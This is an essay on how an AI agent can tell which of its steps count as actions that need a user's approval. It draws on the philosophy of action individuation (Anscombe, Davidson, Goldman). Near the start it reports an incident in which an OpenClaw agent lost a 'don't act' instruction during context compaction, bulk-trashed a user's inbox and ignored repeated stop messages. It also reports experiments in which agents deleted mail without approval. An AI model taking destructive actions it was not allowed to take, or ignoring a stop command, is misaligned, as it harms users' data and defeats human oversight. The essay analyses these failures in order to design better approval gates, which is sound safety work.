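# How an AI agent should decide which of its steps count as actions needing approval

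## Instructions to ask before acting, and how an agent carries them out

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software, such as by searching a mailbox, editing files or running commands. People who give an agent work often add a safeguard such as "ask before acting", but this doesn't specify which parts of the work count as acting. A single command can truthfully be described as moving a file, overwriting another file of the same name, and destroying the only copy of the second file's contents. Philosophers have long disputed whether such descriptions refer to one action or several, a question they call the individuation of action. An agent needs a practical answer because it has to stop before some steps and go ahead with others.

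An instruction of this kind failed in a widely reported case in February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and was first released in November 2025 (Krebs on Security, 2026). She had tried it for weeks on a small test mailbox. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was partway through archiving old mail in some other accounts when she pointed it at her real inbox. She asked it to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete" and added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent began clearing the inbox.

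Willison (2026) reposted Yue's account and described her screenshots, which show the agent searching the mailbox and adding comments to its commands. In one comment, it plans to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except for a keep list. Another reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, Yue sent three messages telling it to stop, the last of which read "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued until she ran to the computer and killed its processes.

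### Trash or permanent deletion

Press accounts described the incident in strong terms. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, wrote that the agents "deleted her entire inbox". The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident entry with AI-generated text, refers to "data loss".

There is little evidence that the emails were permanently lost. Willison describes search commands and comments, but not the command that removed the mail. The comment includes the word "trash". When Yue questioned the agent afterwards, it replied that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails" (quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*). Archived mail stays in the account. Trashed mail stays in Gmail's Trash for 30 days, and the owner can restore it during that time,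 according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. That page also uses "deletes" for moving a message to Trash, so press reports that the agent deleted the emails may have been right in that sense.

Even so, the mail could have been permanently deleted. The agent's commands begin with "gog", which runs a terminal tool for Google services. The documentation of gogcli (2026) from January, a month before the incident, lists a "batch delete" command for mail but no "trash" command, and the tool requested full access to Gmail by default. By July, its maintainers described "batch delete" as permanent and recommended "gmail trash" instead. An agent trying to move mail to Trash in February could therefore have chosen a command that permanently deleted it. The agent's wording suggests that the mail probably went to Trash, but a model's report of what it did is weak evidence, and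 the screenshots are inconclusive.

### A lost instruction

Yue said her real inbox was so large that it "triggered compaction", during which the agent "lost my original instruction". A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and every message the agent reads takes up room there alongside the conversation. When the window is nearly full, typically at 90 to 95 per cent, the agent's software has a model summarise the work so far, then discards the history and continues from the summary, losing anything the summary omits.

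The incident therefore happened because the agent lost an instruction, not because it misclassified a step. Yue had named archiving and deleting in the same sentence that told the agent to wait, so no reading of "action" could have permitted a bulk clear-out without approval. The agent's later reply, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", doesn't show that it had retained the rule, because Yue had just restated the rule in her question.

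Yue's explanation leaves gaps. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files beforehand, but hasn't worked out whether she missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored messages that arrived while it was running. Tom's Hardware reported that commenters told Yue OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop", but none of the messages in the screenshots was that word alone.

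An experiment modelled on the incident supports the core of her account. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave an agent built on gpt-oss-120b tools to list, read and delete mail. They asked it to suggest deletions under the constraint "don't act until I tell you to". They ran 100 sessions, combining 20 random seeds with five wordings of a follow-up message, such as "continue", that did not authorise deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted mail without approval in 30 sessions. This happened in 28 of the 75 sessions where the compaction summary had dropped the constraint, and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it.

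More capable models lose instructions too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents long tasks with three rules against cheating. The first compaction summary dropped about one of the three rules on average. In real sessions between programmers and agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as specifications of what to build. Their explanation is that an agent can recover its goal and progress by re-reading its own files, but a rule the user typed into the conversation exists nowhere else.

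Wang and colleagues reduced this failure by building an extractor that copies such constraints out of the conversation and attaches them to the summary. It preserved more than 90 per cent of them, while the ordinary summarising methods they tested preserved 17 per cent on average.

### When the instruction is still there

Wang and colleagues also tried repeating the constraint in the first message after compaction. The agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions. Forgetting cannot explain those 13 sessions, because the instruction was in the model's context when it acted.

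An instruction to ask first can fail in two ways besides getting lost. The agent may have the instruction but not recognise that a step falls under it (an unrecognised step), as when it moves a message to Trash and treats this as tidying. Or it may recognise that the step needs approval but wrongly conclude that it already has it (a presumed approval), perhaps because the user agreed to something similar an hour earlier.

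Wang and colleagues do not say which of these two explanations applies to each of their 13 sessions, and either is possible. In one session that they print, the summary had recast the job as deleting promotional and spam mail, and an agent reading it could easily assume the deletions were already decided. Yue's agent could have made a similar assumption. She had already set it to archive old mail elsewhere, and the words "this inbox too" could have led it to apply that permission here, even if her final clause had survived.

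Better memory can stop an agent from losing the instruction to ask before acting, but it doesn't fix the other two failures. The agent still has to work out what counts as acting and how far an earlier approval extends. Both depend on how one divides the agent's work into actions, a question the philosophical theories can help answer.

### The tool-call loop and the approval gate

The model inside an agent only produces text. At each turn it receives the user's instruction, the history so far and a list of available tools. It outputs either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as a search for all mail older than 15 February. Ordinary software executes the request on the user's mailbox and adds the result to the history. The model then runs again, and this repeats until it outputs a message instead of a tool call. "Step" is a useful word for one unit of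 this work, usually a single tool call, because it leaves open whether the unit is an action that needs approval.

An agent can ask for approval at two points in the loop. First, the model can write a question to the user instead of making a tool call. Yue relied on this. Her rule existed only as text in the history, so once that text was gone, nothing else prevented the agent from acting on her mail. Second, the software can hold a proposed tool call until a person or a separate reviewer model allows it. This is called an approval gate. Compaction cannot remove it because it is part of the program, not the conversation.

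Someone still has to write the rule for which calls a gate holds for approval. Writing it in terms of calls is awkward because the same call can have very different effects. A "batch delete" with a search query, for example, may remove a single newsletter or ten years of correspondence, depending on what the mailbox contains at the time.

Philosophers distinguish act-types from act-tokens. An act-type is a kind of action, such as deleting. An act-token is one dated performance of it, such as the removal of a particular newsletter from Yue's inbox at 6:02 pm. People phrase their instructions in act-types ("don't delete anything"), but a gate holds or releases a particular step, and executing that step produces act-tokens. So someone has to decide, or a rule has to specify, which act-types each step would exemplify. Theories of individuation differ on whether trashing a message and breaking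 a promise to keep it would be one act-token or two. The name of a command is little help in identifying its act-types. For example, gogcli's documentation has described "delete" as a move to the trash for Drive files and as permanent for batches of mail.

### The inbox task

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Sort my mailbox. Ask before acting." This is now an ordinary job. Hawkins (2026), in *Claude Can Now Send And Reply To Your Gmail*, reported in September that Anthropic's assistant could now send mail as well as read it. While sorting, the agent might take any of eight steps. The two right-hand columns of the table show whether each of two imaginary users would want it to ask first.

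| Step | What is different afterwards | Way back | Lawyer | Shop owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox | Nothing in the mailbox | None needed | No | No |
| Open a message | The message is marked read | Mark it unread | Yes | No |
| Save a draft reply | A new item sits in Drafts | Discard the draft | No | Yes |
| Apply a label | The message carries a label | Remove the label | No | No |
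| Archive a message | It leaves the inbox but stays in the account | Move it back | Yes | No |
| Move a message to Trash | It leaves the inbox, and Gmail purges it after 30 days | Restore it within 30 days | Yes | No |
| Send a reply | Someone else has the reply | None | Yes | Yes |
| Empty Trash | The messages are gone | None the user can count on | Yes | Yes |

The lawyer uses her unread mail as a to-do list. If the agent opens forty messages, they no longer show as unread, and she may miss a deadline even though every message is still there. Archiving or trashing a message also hides work from her, and she might not notice that trashed messages are deleted after 30 days. Drafts do not bother her, because she reads every one before it is sent. The shop owner's mailbox is full of newsletters, and he is happy for the agent to open, archive and trash them, since a month is plenty of time to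 spot a mistake. But he shares the account with a business partner who sends whatever is in Drafts, so a draft the agent saves may be sent before he sees it.

The lawyer wants the agent to ask before opening mail but not before drafting, and the shop owner wants the reverse. Both preferences are reasonable, and neither person is simply more cautious than the other. A developer who tried to serve both with a single setting from lax to strict would either annoy one of them or interrupt each at steps that person considers harmless.

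People who write mail software and advise its users differ on which actions to restrict. In gogcli, one option blocks every change to the user's data and another blocks only sending; the maintainers illustrate the second with creating a draft, which it allows. Another mail tool, gmcli, can send and trash mail but never requests the permission needed for permanent deletion, so even a bug in the program could not permanently delete mail. Implexa's *Gmail automation*, a set of written instructions for agents, requires the agent to show the user the messages and get confirmation before even moving them to a label. Egbon (2026), in *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, warned against letting the assistant send mail without approval. A consultant whom Goldman interviewed also kept sending under human control. For one client's letters to investors, the agent wrote the drafts and a human decided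 whether to send each one.

Even the inbox experiment required a decision about which steps counted as actions. Wang and colleagues told their agent not to act, then counted deleting mail as a violation but not listing or reading it. With only three tools to classify, few people would object to that choice. But if reading a message had also marked it as read, the lawyer would have found violations in sessions that the researchers scored as clean.

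## The view that one action has many descriptions

When an agent opens one of the lawyer's messages, the message also loses its unread mark. On the simplest account, the agent did one thing, which people can describe in more than one way. Philosophers call this the coarse-grained view of action.

### The pump and the light switch

Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), imagined a man who pumps water into a house's supply to poison the people living there. He moves his arm, operates the pump, replenishes the supply and poisons the household. She asked whether these were four actions or one. She answered that "the only distinct action of his that is in question" is moving his arm up and down (quoted in Pfeifer, *Actions and Other Events*, 1989). His fingers are round the handle, so moving his arm is operating the pump. The pump feeds the house, so operating it is replenishing the supply. Each description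 depends on wider circumstances than the one before. If the pipe were disconnected, the same arm movement would poison nobody.

These four descriptions form a chain of means and ends, which the man could recite if someone kept asking him "Why?". Other true descriptions fall outside any such chain. *Anscombe's Intention*, from God and the Good Life, reproduces a passage in which Anscombe describes a man who is sawing a plank, and is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise. He may know that he is sawing a plank but not know that it belongs to Smith.

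Donald Davidson adopted the same view in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a 1963 paper that opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). In his example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. His wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but it was not his reason for alerting the prowler. A reason therefore explains an action only under certain descriptions.

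In "he alerted the prowler by flipping the switch", the link between alerting the prowler and flipping the switch is called the by-relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002) uses this relation to state Anscombe and Davidson's shared thesis that if a person does one thing by doing another, her doing the first is the same action as her doing the second.

### Intentional under some description

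In "Agency" (1971), Davidson asked what separates the things a person does from the things that happen to him. Someone who spills his coffee on purpose has acted. So has someone who empties his cup thinking it holds tea, because he meant to empty the cup, and emptying the cup and spilling the coffee were the same action. But if somebody else jogs his hand, the spill is not his action.

Davidson's criterion is that a person is the agent of an event if what he did was intentional under at least one description. Hamlet intentionally killed the man behind the arras. He did not intentionally kill Polonius, but the man behind the arras was Polonius, so killing Polonius was still Hamlet's action.

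The same range of cases arises with mail tools. An agent may call gogcli's "batch delete" to destroy some messages. It may also make that call expecting the messages to go to Trash, as Yue's agent could have done. If the call destroys them instead, the agent has still destroyed them, though unintentionally. If the agent asks only for a search and a bug in the tool wipes the folder, the loss is a malfunction and not the agent's action.

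Comparing the outcome with the agent's plan is enough to sort these cases, even though it is disputed whether a language model has intentions in Davidson's sense. Agents often write their plans down, as Yue's did in the comments on its commands. An approval rule should cover the agent that expected the messages to go to Trash, because the user loses the mail whatever the agent expected.

### Nothing more than a tool call

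Davidson also argued that a person has nothing more to do once a bodily movement has set events going. In his example, a queen moves her hand and so pours poison into the king's ear. The poison then kills him without any further act by her, so her killing of the king is her movement of her hand, described by what it caused. He concluded: "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." In a note added in 1979, he called the sentence misleading out of context, since moving the earth sounds like more than moving one's body. He meant that the effects of a movement give us further ways to describe it but don't add further actions.

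An AI agent has no body, but the tool-call loop supplies an equivalent. The model emits a call, and then the agent's software, the mail service and the state of the mailbox determine what comes of it. By Davidson's reasoning, the agent never does more than emit a call. It doesn't emit the call and then trash the message as a second deed. (Someone who counts the executing software as part of the agent will draw the line further out, at the request that reaches the mail service, but the argument is the same.)

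McGinn, in *Action and Trying*, objects to Davidson's slogan on the grounds that a paralysed patient can try to move his arm and fail. He suggests that trying is all we ever do. A call held at an approval gate is like the patient's attempt, because the agent has emitted it but has not trashed anything. A reviewer therefore has to judge the call by the descriptions that would be true of it if it ran.

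A passage on Leiter Reports (2011) offers another criticism. It treats walking, eating and writing as activities that extend beyond the body, not as bodily movements plus the events they cause, since a person can walk only on a surface. On that account, trashing a message extends into the mailbox and isn't just a call followed by its effect. This affects where the action ends but gives no reason to count a second action.

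### The accordion effect

The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the name "accordion effect" to the way people stretch or squeeze their account of what someone did. They can say that a man moved his finger, flicked a switch or alerted a prowler, and each consequence of the movement lets them attribute another deed to him. Feinberg wrote of puffing out an action to include an effect. Davidson replied that only the description stretches, because an action that really grew in this way would take more time and so could not be the same action.

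Davidson took the accordion effect to be a mark of agency, because people don't describe other events this way. If Jones swings a bat that hits a ball that breaks a window, people say that Jones broke the window, but not that the bat did. The person must also have done something intentionally. If a wave throws a naval officer against a button that fires a torpedo, the officer has not sunk the ship that the torpedo hits.

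In the inbox task, the accordion effect suggests finding the descriptions of a call by asking what the call would cause. A call that archives a message, for example, would take the message out of the inbox, hide a client's question from the lawyer and perhaps make her miss a deadline. The agent would have done each of these things.

The method is less reliable when another person's decision comes between a step and its result. Davidson considered a case in which Jones intentionally causes Smith to shoot Clifford. Jones does not shoot Clifford, and people may or may not say that Jones killed him. An agent that saves a draft in the shop owner's account is in a similar position, because the business partner decides to send it.

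### The case for counting one action

Davidson's most technical argument starts from adverbs. "Jones buttered the toast in the bathroom with a knife at midnight" implies "Jones buttered the toast". Suppose a logician treats the long sentence as a relation among five things (Jones, the toast, the bathroom, the knife and midnight) and the short one as a relation between two. The sentences then have no logical part in common, and nothing in their form explains why one follows from the other. In "The Logical Form of Action Sentences" (1967), Davidson solved this by giving the verb an extra place for an event:

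∃x (Buttered(Jones, the toast, x) & In(the bathroom, x) & With(a knife, x) & At(midnight, x))

In words, there was an event *x* that was a buttering of the toast by Jones, and it was in the bathroom, with a knife and at midnight. Dropping the last three details leaves "Jones buttered the toast." On this analysis, an action is a particular thing, like a house, and people can describe it in more and more detail.

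Two descriptions of one action can also use different names for the same thing. Someone who flies to the Morning Star flies to the Evening Star, because both are Venus. Likewise, if a spreadsheet is the user's only record of her expenses, an agent that overwrites the spreadsheet overwrites her only record of them.

This doesn't yet show that moving one file can be overwriting another, because "move" and "overwrite" are different verbs. For that Davidson needs his treatment of the queen, on which killing someone is doing something that causes their death. Applied to a command that moves a new file onto an old one of the same name, the argument runs:

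1. To overwrite a file is to do something that causes new contents to replace its old ones.
2. Only one thing the agent did caused new contents to replace the old file's contents, and that was moving the new file.
3. So the agent's overwriting of the old file was its moving of the new file.

The same reasoning applies to destroying the only copy of the old contents. A critic will reject the first premise and say that overwriting is a further act, which the agent performs by doing something that has that effect. Davidson would reply that the agent had nothing left to do after the move.

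Excuses give the view some independent support. In another of Davidson's examples, Cedric burns a scrap of paper and offers the excuse that he didn't know it was a valuable document. This excuses him only because burning the scrap was burning the document. If he had performed two burnings, an innocent account of one would not explain the other. In self-defence, by contrast, the person pleads that he knew that shooting his attacker was defending himself. An agent that reports "I was only moving the file" is offering the same kind of excuse as Cedric. Still, someone who counts two acts can reply that an excuse for one also covers whatever the person did by doing it.

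Another argument for this view is that it counts fewer actions. *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004), a University of Notre Dame seminar handout, says it seems odd to hold that someone who flips a switch performs a very large number of actions. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, who defended the opposing view, replied that he recognised no action that Davidson denied, since both accept that there was a flipping of the switch and a turning on of the light. According to the handout, the number still seems odd, but common sense may be a poor guide to how many actions there are.

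The appeal to economy is stronger as a point about explanation. Both sides must explain how flipping the switch is related to turning on the light. The relation can't be cause and effect, because flipping the switch causes the light to go on but doesn't cause the person to turn it on. If the two are the same action, the relation is simply identity, whereas Goldman had to develop a theory of how one act generates another.

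### The objection from Leibniz's law

Goldman argued against the coarse-grained view using Leibniz's law, which holds that if *x* and *y* are the same thing, whatever is true of *x* is true of *y*. Flipping the switch caused the light to go on, but turning on the light does not seem to have caused the light to go on. If so, flipping the switch and turning on the light are different actions.

Pfeifer sets out the same argument for a shooting, in which pulling the trigger caused the gun to fire but killing the victim did not. The argument was especially awkward for Davidson, who had proposed that events are identical if and only if they have the same causes and the same effects. He later accepted W. V. Quine's criticism of that criterion, but the argument relies only on Leibniz's law, not on the criterion.

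One version of the objection concerns intention. Davidson flipped the switch intentionally but alerted the prowler unintentionally, so the flipping seems to have a property that the alerting lacks. Anscombe answered this in a later paper, "Under a Description". According to the philosophy blog Horseless Telegraph (2011), she held that there is only the action, and that the phrase "under a description" specifies how the word "intentional" applies to it. She was not proposing special entities called actions-under-descriptions, each with its own properties. Similarly, a school may pay someone as a teacher but not as a governor, and she is still one person. Davidson likewise held that "intentionally" describes how the agent saw the action, not a property of the action.

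That reply doesn't work for "caused". If one event caused another, it did so however anyone describes the two, and according to the Notre Dame handout, causal claims probably don't depend on description the way claims about belief do. But Davidson can accept the sentence that sounds false, "His turning on of the light caused the light to go on." Describing an act as turning on the light means describing it as an act that caused the light to go on, so the sentence means that the act that caused the light to go on caused the light to go on. This is true, but it sounds wrong because it explains nothing.

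Davidson distinguished a cause from the features people use to describe it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* gives the example of Jack, whose walking into the room wakes Jill. His walking was also his stomping, so both words refer to the cause, but only "stomping" explains why she woke. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry points out that "the turning on of the light" can refer to the person's act, to the light's coming on or to the whole process, which may be another source of confusion. The light's coming on didn't cause itself, so people who hear the phrase that way are right to deny that the turning on of the light caused the light to come on.

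These replies deal with the causal objection fairly well. Critics also object that a killing seems to last until the victim dies, which makes it unclear when the action ends. Words such as "slow" cause a different problem. Someone who swims the Channel in record time has made a fast swim but a slow crossing, even though the swim and the crossing are the same action. Davidson admitted that he had no satisfactory account of this. "Routine" and "harmless" raise much the same problem. Archiving a message may be routine when described as tidying, but far from routine when described as removing a client's question from the lawyer's view. A reviewer who asks only whether a step is routine will get an answer that depends on the description he has in mind.

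### Any true description can trigger approval

Davidson read "Lying is wrong" as the claim that for any *x*, if *x* is a lie, then *x* is wrong. "Ask before deleting anything" has the same form: for any *x*, if *x* would be a deletion by the agent, the agent must ask before *x*. The rule applies to the particular act, however it is described. If moving the new file would be destroying the only copy of the old one, the move is a deletion and the agent has to ask. On the coarse-grained view, a step needs approval if the rule covers it under any true description.

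Judging a step by its tool's name is therefore a mistake. "Move" accurately describes the command, but the developer who chose the name didn't know what would be in the destination folder. The name leaves out the kind of circumstances that, in Anscombe's example, mean a man moving his arm is also poisoning a household.

A reason to hold a call under one description is a reason to hold it altogether, because the software either runs the call or doesn't. This is true even if "needs approval" is like "intentional", so that a step can need approval as a deletion but not as a move.

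On the coarse-grained view, a step needs approval if any true description of it calls for approval, even if other descriptions sound harmless. The view therefore predicts that an agent may wrongly clear a step after finding one harmless description. For example, an agent about to run the command might describe it as "moving a file", find no conflict with the instruction, and go ahead. It would then have failed to recognise that the step needed approval, even though it remembered the instruction and its description was true.

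The rule is hard to apply as it stands. Miller, in a study of how people describe acts, starts from the claim that any action has infinitely many true descriptions, and no agent can check them all. An instruction as broad as "ask before acting" makes the problem worse, because even a search is something the agent does, so it would have to ask every time. The check becomes manageable only if the agent has a list of the act-types the user cares about. For each type, it can then ask whether the call would be an act of that type if it ran.

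### Opening a message

Suppose the agent opens an unread message from a court in the lawyer's mailbox. In doing so, it fetches the text, reads the message, marks it read and takes an item off her to-do list. On the coarse-grained view, this is one step with four descriptions. An agent that classifies steps by tool name, perhaps "get message", will treat this one as a kind of search and proceed without asking. Under the any-description rule, it should ask first, because the lawyer would want to be consulted before anything is taken off her list.

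The agent also fetches and reads the message in the shop owner's mailbox and marks it as read. But the owner keeps no to-do list there, so the fourth description is false, and he doesn't mind the other three, so the agent can go ahead. If the tool could fetch the text without marking the message as read, the lawyer wouldn't object either, because the message would still be on her list.

The view gives the right answer for both users, but only to someone who knows how the lawyer uses her unread mail. An agent can't learn this from the call or from "ask before acting". If it opens her messages without knowing how she uses them, it has Cedric's excuse, because it did not know that opening them was clearing her list.

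## The view that one step generates many actions

On the rival view, opening the lawyer's message and taking an item off her list are two actions, and the agent does the second by doing the first. Alvin Goldman developed this fine-grained view in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970). The agent's mistake is slightly different on this view. The agent knew it was opening the message but didn't know that it was also performing a second action by doing so, whereas on the single-action view it performed one action and missed a description of it.

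### When two acts are the same

For Goldman, an act-type is a property, such as mowing a lawn or opening a message, that a person can have at a particular time, just as she can have the property of being six feet tall. An act-token is an agent's exemplifying such a property at a time. Goldman's resulting criterion, which Pfeifer quotes, is that act-tokens *A* and *B* are the same exactly when they share an agent, a property and a time. Jaegwon Kim, the other main defender of the view, wrote an event as a triple [x, P, t] of a thing, a property and a time, so two events are the same only if all three entries match.

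When the agent opens the lawyer's message, the opening and the clearing have the same agent and the same time. But they involve different properties, because the agent can open the shop owner's messages without clearing anything off a list, so they are two act-tokens. Different phrases can also name the same property. Löbner (2018), in *Cascades*, repeats Goldman's example that being a bachelor and being an unmarried man are one property. Similarly, "trashing a message" and "moving a message to Trash" name one act-type, so they don't count as two actions.

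In *Action and Crime* (1994), Goldman compared an act-token to the whiteness of a particular sheet of paper. Many sheets are white, but this sheet's whiteness belongs to it alone and couldn't exist without it. He held that each instance of a property is an instance of exactly one property. The redness of a sheet is an instance of redness and not of being coloured, and someone's saying "hello" loudly is not an instance of simply saying "hello". Much of his theory depends on this principle. He acknowledged that some philosophers who accept instances of properties let one instance belong to several properties, and so can still count only one act.

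### The argument from "by"

Goldman's best-known argument uses the by-relation, which he took to have three formal properties:

- It is irreflexive: nobody switches on a light by switching on that light.
- It is asymmetric: if she alerted the burglar by switching on the light, she did not switch on the light by alerting the burglar.
- It is transitive: if she also switched on the light by moving her finger, she alerted the burglar by moving her finger.

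Unlike the by-relation, identity holds between everything and itself, and if *A* is *B* then *B* is *A*. So if someone does one act by doing another, the two can't be the same act. In Goldman's chess example, Jasper checkmates his opponent by moving his queen, and gives him a heart attack by checkmating him. If giving him the heart attack were the same act as moving the queen, Jasper would also have moved his queen by checkmating his opponent, which is absurd.

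Goldman also strengthened the causal objection. Davidson could say that the sentence about turning on the light sounds odd only because it repeats itself. In Goldman's example, Ned plays the piano, which sends Dolly to sleep in one room and wakes Molly in another. If Ned performed only one act, then his putting Dolly to sleep caused Molly to wake up. That sounds false, and it doesn't repeat itself. Pfeifer, who defends the coarse-grained view, replies to a version of this example that the sentence is true but puzzling, because it leaves out that the pianist put one person to sleep with music that the other could hear. This reply is reasonable, so the example probably won't persuade anyone who already counts one act.

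Adverbs are a harder problem for the coarse-grained view, although handling them was supposed to be its strength. On Davidson's analysis, "John alerted the burglar with the floodlight" means that some event was an alerting of the burglar and was done with the floodlight. If that event was also John's flipping of the switch, then he flipped the switch with the floodlight, which is false. Goldman takes this point from the linguist Terence Parsons, along with a second example, in which a spy secretly identifies himself by openly saying the agreed words, that he has come for the garbage. The signalling is secret, though the saying is not. Davidson had already admitted trouble with "slow", but that word depends on a standard of comparison. "With the floodlight" doesn't, so he would need another explanation for it.

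A further argument for counting several acts in one step is that they can have different causes. John has been quarrelling with his wife, and he answers the telephone with a very loud "hello". His tension helped cause his saying "hello" loudly, but he would have said "hello" anyway. The same distinction helps in investigating an agent's mistake. Suppose a user wanted an agent to delete 12 old newsletters, but it deleted 4,000 messages because its search query had no date in it. The missing date explains why it deleted 4,000 messages, but not why it deleted any. A coarse theorist can say that one deletion had several aspects with different causes. Goldman answers that these aspects must then be as finely divided as his acts, so calling them aspects makes the theory no simpler.

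### How one act generates another

If opening the message and clearing the list are two acts, something must connect them more closely than two acts that merely happen together. Goldman called this connection level-generation. His definition, which Löbner quotes in full, comes to this. Act *A* level-generates act *B* if and only if:

1. *A* and *B* are distinct acts of the same agent and are not on the same level.
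2. Neither comes after the other, neither is a temporal part of the other, and the agent does not do one "while also" doing the other.
3. There is a set of conditions C* such that:
   - (a) *A* and C* together entail *B*, but neither does so alone;
   - (b) if the agent had not done *A*, he would not have done *B*;
   - (c) if C* had not obtained, he would not have done *B*, even though he did *A*.

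The circumstances in C* are the generating conditions. For the lawyer's message, they are that it was unread, that opening it with this tool marks it as read, and that she uses unread mail as her to-do list. If any of these had been false, the agent would have opened the message without taking anything off her list.

The other clauses exclude pairs of acts that are related in other ways. They exclude two acts on the same level, meaning that the same act generates both and both generate the same further acts. For example, if the tallest man in a room is also the wealthiest, hitting the tallest man and hitting the wealthiest man are on the same level. The phrase "while also" excludes independent acts that happen at the same time, such as wiggling one's toes while strumming a guitar.

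Clause (b) may seem false of an agent that retries failed calls. If the agent had not made this call, it would have made another a second later and still sent the message. Goldman can answthat the later sending would have been a different act-token because it would have happened at a different time.

Critics found pairs of acts that fit Goldman's definition but that he would not have wanted to include, and in 1994 he conceded that his account may have had flaws. Löbner concludes that the definition gives necessary but not sufficient conditions for generation. This is less of a problem for an approval rule than for a theory of action, because a reviewer can still use clause (c) to look for a circumstance without which the step would have been harmless.

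### The four kinds of generation

In causal generation, act *A* causes some event, and act *B* consists in the agent's causing that event. For example, someone prevents a fly from entering the house by closing a door. Closing the door doesn't cause the act of preventing the fly from entering, just as flipping a switch doesn't cause the act of turning on a light. Emitting a "batch delete" call causally generates destroying the messages in a mailbox, provided that the software and the mail service carry out the call.

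Conventional generation requires a rule that makes doing *A* count as doing *B*. A driver who extends her arm out of the car window signals a turn, and a player who moves his queen to a certain square checkmates his opponent. Under different rules, the driver might only be moving her arm and the player only moving a piece of wood. Similarly, an agent that replies "Confirmed" to a court's proposed hearing date may accept the date on the lawyer's behalf.

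Simple generation depends only on the circumstances and needs no rule or effect. If George has jumped six feet, someone who jumps six feet three inches outjumps him. The circumstance can also be a state of mind. Dangling a line in the water is fishing only if the person hopes to catch something. If the lawyer promised a client that nobody else would read his letters, an agent that opens one may do what she promised would not happen, without changing the letter.

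In augmentation generation, *B* is *A* with some detail or circumstance added. Saying "hello" generates saying "hello" loudly, and running generates running at eight miles an hour. Goldman found this kind less attractive than the others because nobody runs at eight miles an hour "by" running. Löbner separates it from the others because saying "hello" loudly entails saying "hello", whereas turning on a light doesn't entail flipping a switch, since a motion detector could also turn it on.

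A reviewer can often see the details that augmentation adds, such as the recipient of a message or the name of a folder, in the arguments of the tool call. The other three kinds usually depend on something outside the call, such as how a mail server behaves, a business rule or a promise.

### Basic acts and successive acts

When a person does one thing by doing another, the chain of acts eventually ends. Someone turns on a light by flipping a switch and flips the switch by moving a finger, but she usually doesn't move her finger by doing anything else. Goldman called such acts basic. Roughly, a basic act-type is one that a person in normal condition performs whenever he wants to, without relying on knowledge of what causes or generates what. The University of Notre Dame handout adds that a particular instance of a basic act-type may not be basic. For example, a person who lifts his right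 arm with his left hand has raised his right arm by doing something else.

For an AI agent, the natural candidate for a basic action is emitting a tool call. To send mail with a tool, the agent has to know that the tool sends mail, but it can produce the text of the call without knowing this. Goldman's definition relies on what the agent wants, but an approval rule doesn't have to settle whether a language model wants anything. Baier's *Ways and Means* calls level-generation a useful concept but rejects Goldman's analysis of basic action. A reviewer can also use the concept without that analysis, because the reviewer needs only a lowest act to start from, and the agent's software logs one for every step.

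Clause 2 rules out generation between acts that follow one another. Goldman's test is whether it is correct to say that the agent did one thing "and then" the other. An agent that searches the mailbox and then archives a message has performed two successive acts. It might never have found the message without the search, but it did not archive the message by searching.

Goldman gave the example of a man who drives a nail into a wall with four swings of a hammer. Each swing generates driving the nail in a little way, but only the larger act made up of all four generates driving the nail into the wall. Similarly, when an agent clears an inbox with 400 calls that each trash one message, the whole series generates clearing the inbox. The last call generates, at most, finishing the job. A reviewer that judges each call separately will therefore miss the larger act of clearing the inbox.

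### An act tree for one reply

Goldman drew these relations as trees with a basic act at the root. In his example, a politician moves his head from side to side and thereby indicates refusal, declines a nomination for vice-president, breaks a long-standing tradition and disappoints his followers. The same movement upsets his glasses. Upsetting the glasses belongs on a separate branch because he doesn't decline the nomination by upsetting them.

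A mail agent can accept an offer just as easily. Suppose a supplier offers the shop owner 300 candles at a fixed price until Friday. The shop requires its manager to see every offer before anyone answers it. The owner, tired of approving every reply, now lets the agent send routine ones. The agent finds the offer and replies, "Yes, we'll take them," before the manager has seen it.

| Act | Arises from | Kind of generation | Generating condition | Where the condition can be found |
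|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emitting the call | Nothing (the root) | None; this is the basic act | None | Not applicable |
| Transmitting the reply | Emitting the call | Causal | The account is connected and the mail service accepts the request | The tool's name and documentation, and the state of the connection |
| Accepting the offer | Transmitting the reply | Conventional | The offer is open, and saying yes to it counts as acceptance | The supplier's message and ordinary business practice |
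| Accepting the offer before the manager has seen it | Accepting the offer | Augmentation | The manager has not seen the offer | The manager, or her own records |
| Breaking the shop's rule | Accepting the offer before the manager has seen it | Conventional | The shop requires her to see offers first | The owner's instructions, if he wrote the rule down |
| Ordering more candles than the stockroom can hold | Accepting the offer | Simple | The stockroom has space for 100 | The stockroom or the stock records |

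If the manager had read the offer that morning, the same call with the same text would still have accepted it but would not have broken the rule. Overfilling the stockroom is on a separate branch, because the stockroom would be overfull even with her approval, and the agent doesn't overfill it by going behind her back.

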